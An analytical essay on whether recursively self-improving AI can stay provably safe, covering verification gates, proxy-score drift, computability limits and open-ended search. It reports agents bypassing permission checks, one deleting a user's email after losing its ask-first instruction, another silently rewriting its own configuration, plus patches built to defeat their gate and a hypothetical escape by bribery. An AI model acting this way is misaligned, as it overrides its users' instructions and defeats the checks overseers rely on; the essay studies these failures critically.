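# Capability and Safety in Recursively Self-Improving AI: Is the Trade-off an Impossibility?

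## The claim and the terms it depends on

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the means by which it, or its successor, will improve next. A program that learns to play better chess has improved, but one that learns to write better learning programs and then runs them on itself has started to improve recursively. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes such a system as getting "better at getting better".

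Some researchers argue that a recursively self-improving AI cannot also be safe in any sense that people could check. Their argument is roughly that if the system may rebuild itself freely, nobody can foresee what it will become, and if it may make only changes that are proven safe, it will run out of changes worth making. Some steps of this argument rest on theorems and others on much looser reasoning. Authors also use "safe", "improve" and "cannot" differently, so a good part of the dispute is about definitions.

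### From Good's machine to working systems

The idea goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that programmers build a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) added that once a machine had the latent intelligence of an infant Newton, people could teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

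The better-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop that proviso. In the abstract, Good already raised the problem of predicting what such machines would build. Ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

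For decades there was little to test the claim on. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. As late as 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presented a coding agent that edits its own Python code, with each edit evaluated on programming benchmarks.

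By the autumn of 2026, several start-ups had made recursive self-improvement their business, and the largest AI companies had begun to pursue it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a small trial in which he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it. Conitzer says the trial mostly shows that AI can carry out many of the steps, and that it remains open whether AI could build a successor better than itself. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is more doubtful. He discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests changes to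 algorithms, including some used in training its own language model. He grants that both systems improve parts of the machinery they use to make improvements, but denies that either comes close to self-sustaining acceleration.

We can ask the safety question without settling that disagreement. Once AI systems do part of AI research, a person or a system must decide which of their changes to keep, and that decision can go wrong long before any explosive growth in capability.

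People also disagree about whether the process has already begun. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that was to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the members found that they had different processes in mind. It was unclear whether the term covers a process in which humans still do some of the steps, or one in which the AI does everything and humans only approve. Anthropic's definition, as quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, requires a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a looser one, in which the loop may include many AI agents, human researchers and automatic evaluators, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The looser definition is more useful for questions of safety,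 because a human who approves changes without understanding them is formally in the loop but provides little protection.

### Three levels of self-change

Self-modification is any lasting change a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), memory, tools or update procedure. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of change, and only the upper two are self-modification in this sense.

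- Revision within one task. An agent writes a function, sees a test fail and rewrites the function. When the task ends, nothing of the episode remains in the agent.
- Lasting change to the system. The agent saves the repair as a reusable skill, or edits its standing instructions, and later tasks start from there.
- Change to the procedure that makes and approves changes. The agent rewrites the routine that generates candidate modifications, or the tests that decide which ones to keep.

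*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of improvement as four steps: diagnose a limitation, propose revisions, evaluate them, and implement the ones that pass. The paper calls the process recursive when the system applies these steps to the update procedure itself.

The harm a mistake does depends on the level at which it occurs. Gong and colleagues describe two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again, and a model trained on that agent's work may learn to do the same. A change to the procedure that approves modifications has an even wider effect, because every later modification is then judged differently. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*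 (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots, where an updated controller may exceed the assumptions behind its safety guard, and a revised learning procedure may change what the guard has to cover.

These definitions don't guarantee that a system will keep improving. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own source code. It might get 20 per cent faster on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and no faster after a few more. It is not known whether any system can keep improving without limit, but the argument about safety mostly assumes that one can.

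### A coding agent and its gate

A coding agent illustrates most of the remaining terms. The agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running programs, and it fixes bugs in software. Its own instructions, tools and search routines are stored in an ordinary code repository, and it may propose patches to them. A gate accepts or rejects each patch before it takes effect. If the gate accepts, the patched agent is the successor, and it proposes the next patch. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a real system of roughly this kind.

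Suppose the agent proposes two patches that save time. One makes it remember where files are, and the other makes it skip the permission check before it deletes a file. The designers care about the true score, which is how well the agent would do over all the work it will ever encounter, counting any harm it causes. Nobody can compute that, so the gate relies on a proxy score, which is a bounded measurement such as the number of repairs completed on 200 test tasks with ten minutes for each. Both patches raise the proxy score, but only the file-finding patch raises the true score.

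A gate is sound if it never accepts a modification that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, write this out for the property of being an improvement. Let *p* be the present agent, *q* the patched one, *J* the true score and *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 the gate's acceptance. Then:

- soundness: if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, then *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), for all *p* and *q*;
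- completeness: if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), then *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, for all *p* and *q*.

A gate can be sound by rejecting every patch or complete by accepting every patch, but getting both is hard. It also matters which property the gate checks, because a gate can be sound for safety without being a reliable test of improvement.

A specification is an exact statement of the property to be proved, such as "the agent deletes no file outside the project folder." "The agent behaves well" is too vague to serve as one. A system is provably safe when a mathematical proof shows that it satisfies a stated safety specification under stated assumptions, for instance that the operating system reports folder locations correctly. The proof guarantees only what the specification states, so an agent that provably respects the folder rule might still send the folder's contents to a stranger. Yampolskiy adds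 that a proof holds only for the exact code it was written for, so each accepted patch needs a new proof, although he suspects that re-proving slightly altered code is easier than starting afresh.

Small errors can add up to drift, the gradual loss of a wanted property over a long series of accepted modifications. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the aim as two conditions on the gate. The probability of accepting an unsafe modification, summed over all rounds, must stay finite, and the gate must keep accepting beneficial modifications at a rate that does not shrink to zero. Even an error rate of one in a thousand fails the first condition if it never falls, because the sum grows without bound.

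### The argument in two halves

With these terms the argument comes to four premises. The first half concerns a system that may change itself freely.

1. A system that may change any part of itself, including its update procedure, will come to behave in ways that nobody can predict.
2. Nobody can assure the safety of behaviour that nobody can predict.

It follows that nobody can assure the safety of a system that modifies itself freely. The second half of the claim is about a system that must have a proof before it modifies itself.

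3. A system that must remain provably safe can adopt only changes whose safety somebody, or some program, can prove.
4. The best changes, the ones that open new routes to further improvement, lie outside that set.

So the provably safe system eventually stops finding new ways to improve. Since every system either has to wait for proof or does not, the two halves of the argument seem to make the trade-off unavoidable.

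Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, count loss of predictability among the defining hazards of agents that generate new behaviour indefinitely. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had earlier asked whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of open-ended search, which is search that keeps producing new and useful things without a fixed final goal. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain adds, in the Harvard Gazette interview, that each generation may hand the next the job of refining the definition of "better", and that after a few generations the descendants could be quite unlike their ancestors. These sources support premise 1 by giving reasons to expect surprises, but they don't prove that surprises make safety impossible, as premise 2 claims. Premise 2 looks doubtful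 as it stands, because people sometimes ensure one property of a thing whose behaviour they cannot otherwise foresee. For example, if the operating system blocks every deletion outside the project folder, the folder rule holds whatever patch the agent thinks of next, provided that no patch can alter the block.

Premise 4 has some mathematical support. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires proof of improvement will, in their general setting, miss infinitely many genuine improvements. This is weaker than what the premise needs, because the gate could still have an endless supply of improvements to accept, just as someone limited to even numbers never runs out of numbers. The result also concerns proofs that a patch is an improvement, while premise 3 requires only proofs that it is safe. A designer could require proof of safety and accept ordinary testing as evidence of improvement.

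### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on both sides tend to move between three conclusions of very different strength.

| Claim | Content | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict impossibility claim | No system can both improve itself without limit and remain provably safe | One counterexample refutes it; only a proof about every possible system confirms it |
| No-general-checker claim | No single automatic gate can be sound and complete for every system and every modification | A theorem can prove it; experiments cannot refute it |
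| Cost claim | More assurance of safety means less improvement, by an amount that depends on the method | Measurement, one method at a time |

The strict impossibility claim is false if taken literally. Given enough memory, a program that keeps adding prime numbers to a table, and uses the table to find more, improves forever. A short proof would show that it writes only to its table. Nobody who defends the claim has such a program in mind. A meaningful counterexample needs creative capacity, the ability to find useful solutions or modifications that the designers did not list in advance. It would also have to be a design with a proof, because every experiment ends and so cannot demonstrate improvement without limit.

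The no-general-checker claim is about gates, and it does not imply the strict claim. Even if no single gate works in every case, each case might still have a gate that works. A particular agent might confine itself to patches of a kind that its own gate can judge, and the theorem does not rule this out. Moser and colleagues state explicitly that their results do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur, and their theorem does not cover gates that consult a human.

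Gumbau Mezquita (2026) moves from this claim to the strict one in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next self-modification. From this he derives a "Safety–Generality Dichotomy", which says that an algorithm can certify a system's continued safety only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. He adds that this does not make self-modifying systems unsafe. But the dichotomy is stronger than the theorem supports. For example, a program that alternates forever between two harmless functions never stops changing what it computes, yet it is easy to certify.

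*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical", and that developers must therefore either limit capability or accept a risk they cannot remove. Two of its reasons are that safe policies make up a vanishing share of all possible policies, and that verifying safety belongs to a class of problems (coNP-complete) for which nobody knows a fast general method. Neither reason supports so strong a conclusion. Things that make up a vanishing share of a set can still be easy to find, as fractions are among the real numbers. A problem that is slow to solve in the worst case may also be quick to solve in a particular case.

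The cost claim is the most modest of the three and the hardest to settle in general, because the answer is a quantity. To measure it for the coding agent, someone would run the agent twice from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, once with a strict gate and once with a lax one, and compare the true scores as well as they can. The result would hold only for that gate and that kind of work. The difference might be large or close to zero, and the strict gate might even lead to the higher score. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that a robot which breaks its gripper while practising also loses all the practice that would have followed, so a safety constraint may help that robot improve more than it would without one.

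## Does creativity require unpredictability, and does unpredictability mean danger?

The first half of the argument is that free self-modification makes a system unpredictable, and that unpredictability makes it dangerous. Defenders support the first step by arguing that creative processes are inherently surprising and that a less intelligent observer cannot foresee what a more intelligent system will do. Both reasons are partly right, but neither shows that unpredictable systems are dangerous.

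### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues begin by contrasting open-ended search with ordinary machine learning, where the designer rewards the goal itself. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search nobody knows how to reward the goal directly, so the designer sets up incentives and guesses that something valuable will come of them. The approach is modeled on biological evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction and still produced human intelligence.

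Such a designer can lose control at two points. The incentives may not lead to what the designer had in mind, and the agents that emerge may not pursue the incentives. The second happened in human evolution, where sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, and people then invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think that most of what people value, including love, justice and intellectual life, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's incentive, so they don't regard this as simply a failure. A designer who made agents strictly follow the original incentive might therefore lose the best of what the search could produce.

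The paper compares two societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on, and they discover much less. The paper notes that real research communities fall somewhere in between. Security researchers, for example, try to disclose software vulnerabilities responsibly.

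Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether the tension can be resolved, and the biological evidence they cite is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and tamed foxes within 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and did not solve the problem they were brought in for. The outcomes differed possibly because breeders inspect the trait they want in every generation, while the people who released the toads acted only once. If so, checking each modification is more useful than choosing the starting conditions carefully, though a few animal stories are thin evidence. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose measuring unpredictability directly by running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, letting the copies continue with different random numbers, and seeing how far apart they end up.

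Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures suggest that the project grew faster than anyone could check it, but they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because there is no comparison with a slower project or with the same project under stricter checks.

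### Novel to whom?

Whether creativity involves unpredictability depends partly on how we define it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies the first *t* of them and uses what they have learned to predict artifact number *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E stands for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable:

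- novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)];
- learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer who stops learning today will always encounter more surprising artifacts later, but an observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts any given artifact better. Together, these two conditions exclude noise. A television showing random static stops being novel once the viewer has learned that it is random. If somebody keeps switching it to channels with unrelated random patterns, it keeps surprising the viewer, but watching the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

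So this kind of creativity includes some unpredictability by definition, and Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". Sheth and colleagues derive from the novelty condition that such systems are intrinsically unpredictable. The derivation is valid, but it applies to an observer who has stopped learning. Observers who keep watching make better predictions over time, although the definition doesn't guarantee that those predictions ever become reliable.

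The definition also lets the observer choose what to predict. Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer who already knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts only how often AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, will win against that strategy. No version of AlphaZero is novel to this observer, though the program astonishes professional players. Another observer might predict only whether each move will be legal. If the program never makes an illegal move, this observer's loss is always zero, and the program isn't open-ended to them at all. A system can therefore keep inventing surprising things while remaining completely predictable in one particular respect.

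For safety, the question is whether harm can be such a respect. Sheth and colleagues measure harm separately from surprise. They describe a failure in which one artifact looks acceptably safe to today's observer but a later artifact exceeds the acceptable risk. Such failures can happen, but the definition of open-endedness doesn't make them inevitable. A program that composes ever stranger music could be open-ended for its listeners and harm none of them. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment, meaning agreement with human values.

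Under this definition, which requires learnability, the most worrying systems stop being open-ended for people if their products become too complex for people to learn from. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human observers must be able to keep following a system's products for it to be useful as well as safe. But the second reason for expecting unpredictability suggests that people will not be able to do so for long.

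### Predicting a more intelligent system

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world. Vinge's evidence was mostly that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also gave an early version of the trade-off between capability and safety. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the unrestricted one. He didn't argue for the claim that such rules would reduce ability, and even if he was right, it doesn't follow that a safe superhuman machine is impossible.

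Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of his claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions as the system and would be as smart as it is. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves exactly could play at least as well by making those moves.

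This reasoning shows only that nobody can predict every decision. People might still be able to predict most decisions, or all the ones that matter. Even a beginner can predict the strongest chess program's move when it has only one legal move. The proof also doesn't account for how long a prediction may take. Someone with a copy of the program and a few centuries could work through its code by hand and find its next move without being a good chess player. Testers who run a copy of a system before releasing it do much the same thing faster, though only for the situations they think of trying.

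Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this caveat. He also cites work showing that some physical processes are unpredictable in detail but predictable on a coarser scale. He still concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, although people can aim for safer AI. The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because it is about predicting actions, and he would need a further argument to connect that with safety.

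In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody needs to know the exact next move of the Go program AlphaGo. But they argue that people do need to know whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as humanity's survival. Knowing the system's goals would help, but they doubt that anyone can know a trained system's goals without first being able to predict what it will do. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot may have learned to find red squares, or it may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it will paint the ground red once it has paint.

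Their main argument concerns self-prediction. It has two premises.

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system existed, the system could run it on itself and know in advance whether its deliberation would lead to harmful behaviour.

They conclude that no such algorithm can exist. The first premise rests on intuition, as they say themselves, and the second assumes that the algorithm is simpler than the system it judges. They also accept that the argument fails for predictions that are merely very probable, since people make those about themselves all the time. For example, a person can be fairly confident, without thinking hard, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument, if sound, would rule out only proofs of safety. They doubt that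 probabilities are good enough when human survival is at stake, unless someone can prove how large the error might be.

I don't think the argument rules out proofs of safety either. It assumes that whether harm occurs depends on what the system decides. A prisoner in a securely locked cell may not know what he will decide tonight, but he knows he will still be there tomorrow morning. Likewise, a coding agent whose operating system enforces the folder rule can know that it will delete nothing outside the project folder, even though it still has to deliberate about everything else. The paper also cites the good regulator theorem, which it takes to mean that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it. It raises the concern that a controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI and need as much checking. But the block that enforces the folder rule controls only deletions,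 so it doesn't need a model of the whole agent.

### Actions, outcomes and guarantees

A chess program shows how a guarantee can coexist with surprise. In a common design, one part of the program, the move generator, lists every legal move in the current position. Another part, the search, looks ahead and gives each move on the list a score. If *L*(*s*) is the list for position *s* and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the score of move *a*, the program plays

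*m* = the move *a* in *L*(*s*) with the highest *f*(*s*, *a*).

The list contains only legal moves and *m* comes from the list, so *m* is legal. This proof does not depend on *f*. The scores could come from a table of piece values or from a neural network that nobody understands, and programmers could install a better *f* every week. The program would keep getting stronger and its moves would stay legal, provided the move generator is correct and the program has no other way to make a move.

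People usually can't predict the actions of a program like Deep Blue or AlphaZero. Yampolskiy notes that their developers did not know which move their system would make on each turn.

They can often predict the outcome, though. *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, compares the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with a weaker player called Mr. G. An amateur guessing either player's next move can only name the move that looks best to the amateur, so the guess is the same for both. But an amateur who believes Kasparov is better will give him a higher chance of winning. Such forecasts typically rely on a player's record, which can mislead. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero. The researchers found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, so any forecast that these programs would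 always beat amateurs was wrong.

The program's moves are guaranteed to be legal because of how it works, so the guarantee holds against every opponent, including those the developers never imagined.

For the coding agent, predicting an action means predicting the text of its next patch, predicting an outcome means estimating how often it will finish a job without damage, and guaranteeing a property means proving that it keeps the folder rule. A gate for a more capable successor can't rely on predicting its actions. Under Vinge's Principle, which Yampolskiy quotes, an agent that designs another agent or modifies its own code has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. So does a human who approves the successor. In both cases the gate can use test results or a proof about the design.

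Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a small experiment in which a search must discover as many new robot behaviors as it can without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. They ask whether a search can avoid such behaviors at all and, if it can, how much effort it takes to avoid them with a given level of confidence. The experiment would let researchers measure the conflict between creativity and control.

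### Where the chess comparison breaks down

Defenders of the original argument can fairly reply that chess is an unusually easy case. The rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal in every position. Nobody has comparable rules for which actions are harmful, and even partial ones are difficult to write for a real system. Excluding illegal moves also doesn't weaken the chess program, because those moves can't help it win. But a coding agent confined to a list of approved operations might lose some of its best patches along with the harmful ones.

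A novice can't predict a strong program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and upset the pieces on the board. Yudkowsky uses this example to show that a system can be impossible to predict in one domain but easy to predict in a larger one. But he warns that every computer is part of the physical world. A proof that a tic-tac-toe program makes only legal moves would not rule out a scenario he imagines, in which the program turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander money to punch its opponent.

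Yudkowsky describes a harder case, in which people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not realise that it could cool a house. So any list of forbidden actions will miss the ones its writers couldn't imagine. A list of permitted actions works better because it blocks everything else, though permitted actions can still do harm in combination.

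Self-modification adds a problem that an ordinary chess program doesn't have. If the program replaces its move generator *L* with a faster one, *L′*, the old proof doesn't cover *L′*. The designers could prevent any modification of the move generator, or they could have the gate accept *L′* only with a proof that it, too, lists only legal moves. If every replacement meets that condition, the guarantee holds for each new version, and *f* can keep changing without any proof. Either way, the designers have to be sure that the program can't bypass the gate or make moves by some other route.

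Sheth and colleagues report two incidents in which agents got past their safeguards. One OpenClaw agent had been instructed to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The paper presents the first incident as an example of unpredictability and the second as drifting alignment. I think the simpler explanation for both is that the safeguards were text that the agent's own software could erase or rewrite. If the mail service had required the user to confirm every deletion, the first agent could not have deleted the email on its own, however it behaved.

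A modest version of the premise about unpredictability is true. Nobody can foresee everything a system will do if it keeps inventing things or is more capable than the people watching it. The other premise, that nobody can assure the safety of unpredictable behaviour, is not always true, as the chess program shows. It is still a reasonable concern where nobody can state the harm precisely, because people must then rely on forecasts, which are sometimes wrong. It is also a reasonable concern where a system may rewrite whatever enforces its limits, unless someone can prove something about the rewrites it will accept.

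## What computability theory rules out

A gate for a self-modifying system has to judge programs that nobody has run yet. Computability theory studies which questions a computer can answer, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can answer certain questions about every program. Several papers apply this to AI safety, and some conclude that nobody can keep a self-improving AI provably safe. The main theorems in these papers are mostly sound, but the conclusions often go well beyond what the theorems prove.

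### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. A short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it ever stops. A tool that could determine whether any given program halts would settle this old problem.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. If such a program *H* existed, it could be used to write another program, *D*. Given the text of any program *p*, *D* would use *H* to find out whether *p* halts when it receives its own text as input. *D* would then do the opposite, looping forever if *p* would halt and halting if *p* would loop. When run on its own text, *D* would therefore do the opposite of whatever *H* output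 about it. *H* would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, *D* differs from each row in the cell on the diagonal.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He considered properties that depend only on a program's behaviour (which output, if any, it gives for each input) and that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no algorithm can decide any such property correctly for every program. One example is "never issues a command to delete a file outside the project folder". The theorem does not cover "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns the program's text and is easy for a computer to check.

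The folder rule shows how the proof works. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a wrapper that simulates *M* on *w* and, if the simulation finishes, deletes a file outside the folder. The wrapper breaks the rule exactly when *M* halts on *w*. A tool that could check the folder rule for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proves that every checker fails on some program, but no single program makes every checker fail. For any one program, either the checker that always answers "safe" or the checker that always answers "unsafe" is right. Those two checkers are useless, but they show that undecidability is a property of a whole class of programs, not of a single program. The sentence "no algorithm can tell whether any program is safe" is therefore true only if it means that no algorithm can do this for all programs, not that no algorithm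 can do it for even one.

### A patch that defeats its gate

Moser and colleagues apply the diagonal argument to self-improvement. They use a very simple true score *J*, which is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The present agent *p* outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0, and any patched agent that scores 1 is an improvement. The gate *V* is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects the patch. The troublesome patched agent *q* works as follows.

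1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q* itself.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like *q* can feed its own text to the gate. If the gate accepts *q*, then *J*(*q*) = 0, so *q* isn't an improvement and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *J*(*q*) = 1, so *q* is an improvement and the gate is not complete. The same construction works against every gate that always finishes, so no such gate is both sound and complete.

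Beyond the toy score, the result holds for any score that depends only on behaviour and takes at least two values, one better than the other. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds a concrete patch that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They regard it as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which an agent learns what its tests reward and works towards that instead of the real goal.

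A gate known to be sound must reject the patch *q*, which makes *q* a real improvement that the gate misses. Anyone who knows the gate is sound can work this out in a few lines and write a second gate that accepts *q*. Another patch will cause the same problem for the second gate, but both people and programs can judge *q* correctly. The theorem also doesn't force a sound gate to accept anything bad.

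### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can always find an improvement when the agent's list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that produces the list. This task requires less of the gate than judging every patch correctly. Their list has *q* in first place and then the unchanged agent *p* repeated forever, and this time *q* outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise. If the search picks *q*, it has picked a patch that isn't an improvement. If it doesn't, *q* is the only improvement on the list, and the search has either returned *p* or wrongly reported that the list contains no improvement.

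Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, even if it only has to be right with a probability of at least two thirds. Because the gate finishes whatever the coins show, it can use only a limited number of tosses on any given patch. A deterministic program could therefore run through every possible sequence of tosses, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept the patch if the total is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem has already ruled out.

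Hiding the gate's code from the agent makes it harder for the agent to write *q* on purpose. But *q* is still a possible program, so a guarantee covering all programs is still false. Hiding the code also tends to become less effective over time, since an agent that sees enough acceptances and rejections can learn to predict them. If the gate changes its behaviour over time, there is a different patch like *q* for each of its states.

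These arguments all concern guarantees that cover every conceivable patch. A designer may care only about the patches a particular agent will propose, and secrecy might then help a good deal. Moser and colleagues accept that their construction fails if the agent gets no feedback from the gate and cannot model it, though they consider this a strong restriction.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears if the gate uses a proxy score with fixed limits. Moser and colleagues limit the number of proposals to *B*, the number of steps for testing each agent to *T*, and the number of steps for generating each proposal. The search generates the proposals one by one, runs each for at most *T* steps, and returns the first that scores higher than the present agent within that time. Because of these limits, the search always finishes, and it returns only patches that raise the proxy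 score. If every proposal is generated within its step limit and one of them raises the score, the search will find an improvement.

The patch *q* is harmless here. To do the opposite of what the search decides, *q* would have to run the whole search itself. That takes more than *T* steps, because the search includes testing *q* for up to *T* steps. So *q* runs out of time and scores 0. The limits may also grow as the agent improves, if the gate can compute them in advance.

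A similar result holds for an agent that acts in an environment, if the numbers of possible actions, observations and time steps are finite, the agent's computing time per step is capped, and the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. A correct checking procedure then exists, but exhaustive checking may take too long to be practical. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the search might have to consider 10²⁰ different histories for a single patch.

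More importantly, the guarantee covers only the proxy score. An accepted patch lets the coding agent complete more of its 200 test tasks within the ten-minute limit for each, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the agent performs on other tasks or when it runs for longer.

### A rising proxy score and a falling true score

That gap can grow with each round. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every accepted patch raises the proxy score and lowers the true score. An example with four tasks shows how. The true score counts the tasks an agent gets right, however long it takes, and the proxy score counts only those it gets right within a time limit. In the table, "slow" means the agent gives the right answer just after the limit.

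| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one patch | right in time | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After two patches | right in time | right in time | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each patch makes one task fast and ruins another. The ruined task was already too slow to count towards the proxy score, so the proxy score rises by one while the true score falls by one. A gate that is sound and complete for the proxy score accepts both patches. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the gate or try to fool it.

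In this case, the designers can catch the loss simply by repeating the tests now and then with a longer time limit. The original agent then scores 4 and its successor's successor scores 2, so the designers can go back to the original if they have kept a copy. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the loss can grow when an agent adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

The example is also milder than it could be. Any task that an agent gets right in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can never fall below the proxy score, and the loss cannot exceed 2. A proxy that gives credit for wrong answers, such as a test suite that a program can pass without fixing the bug, does not limit the loss in this way. The construction proves that drift can happen even when the gate is flawless, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs in real agents.

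### Will the successor still be safe?

The theorems so far concern improvement, but Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. He writes Φ for the update rule, so that if *x* is the text of a program, Φ(*x*) is the text of its successor. Every behaviour counts as either safe or unsafe. He proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *x* and Φ(*x*) have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same status as the successor. The theorem applies if the successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, and if some programs keep their status and others change it.

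He draws two further conclusions from this that do not follow from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even if the program itself is known to be safe. The second is his dichotomy, which says that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

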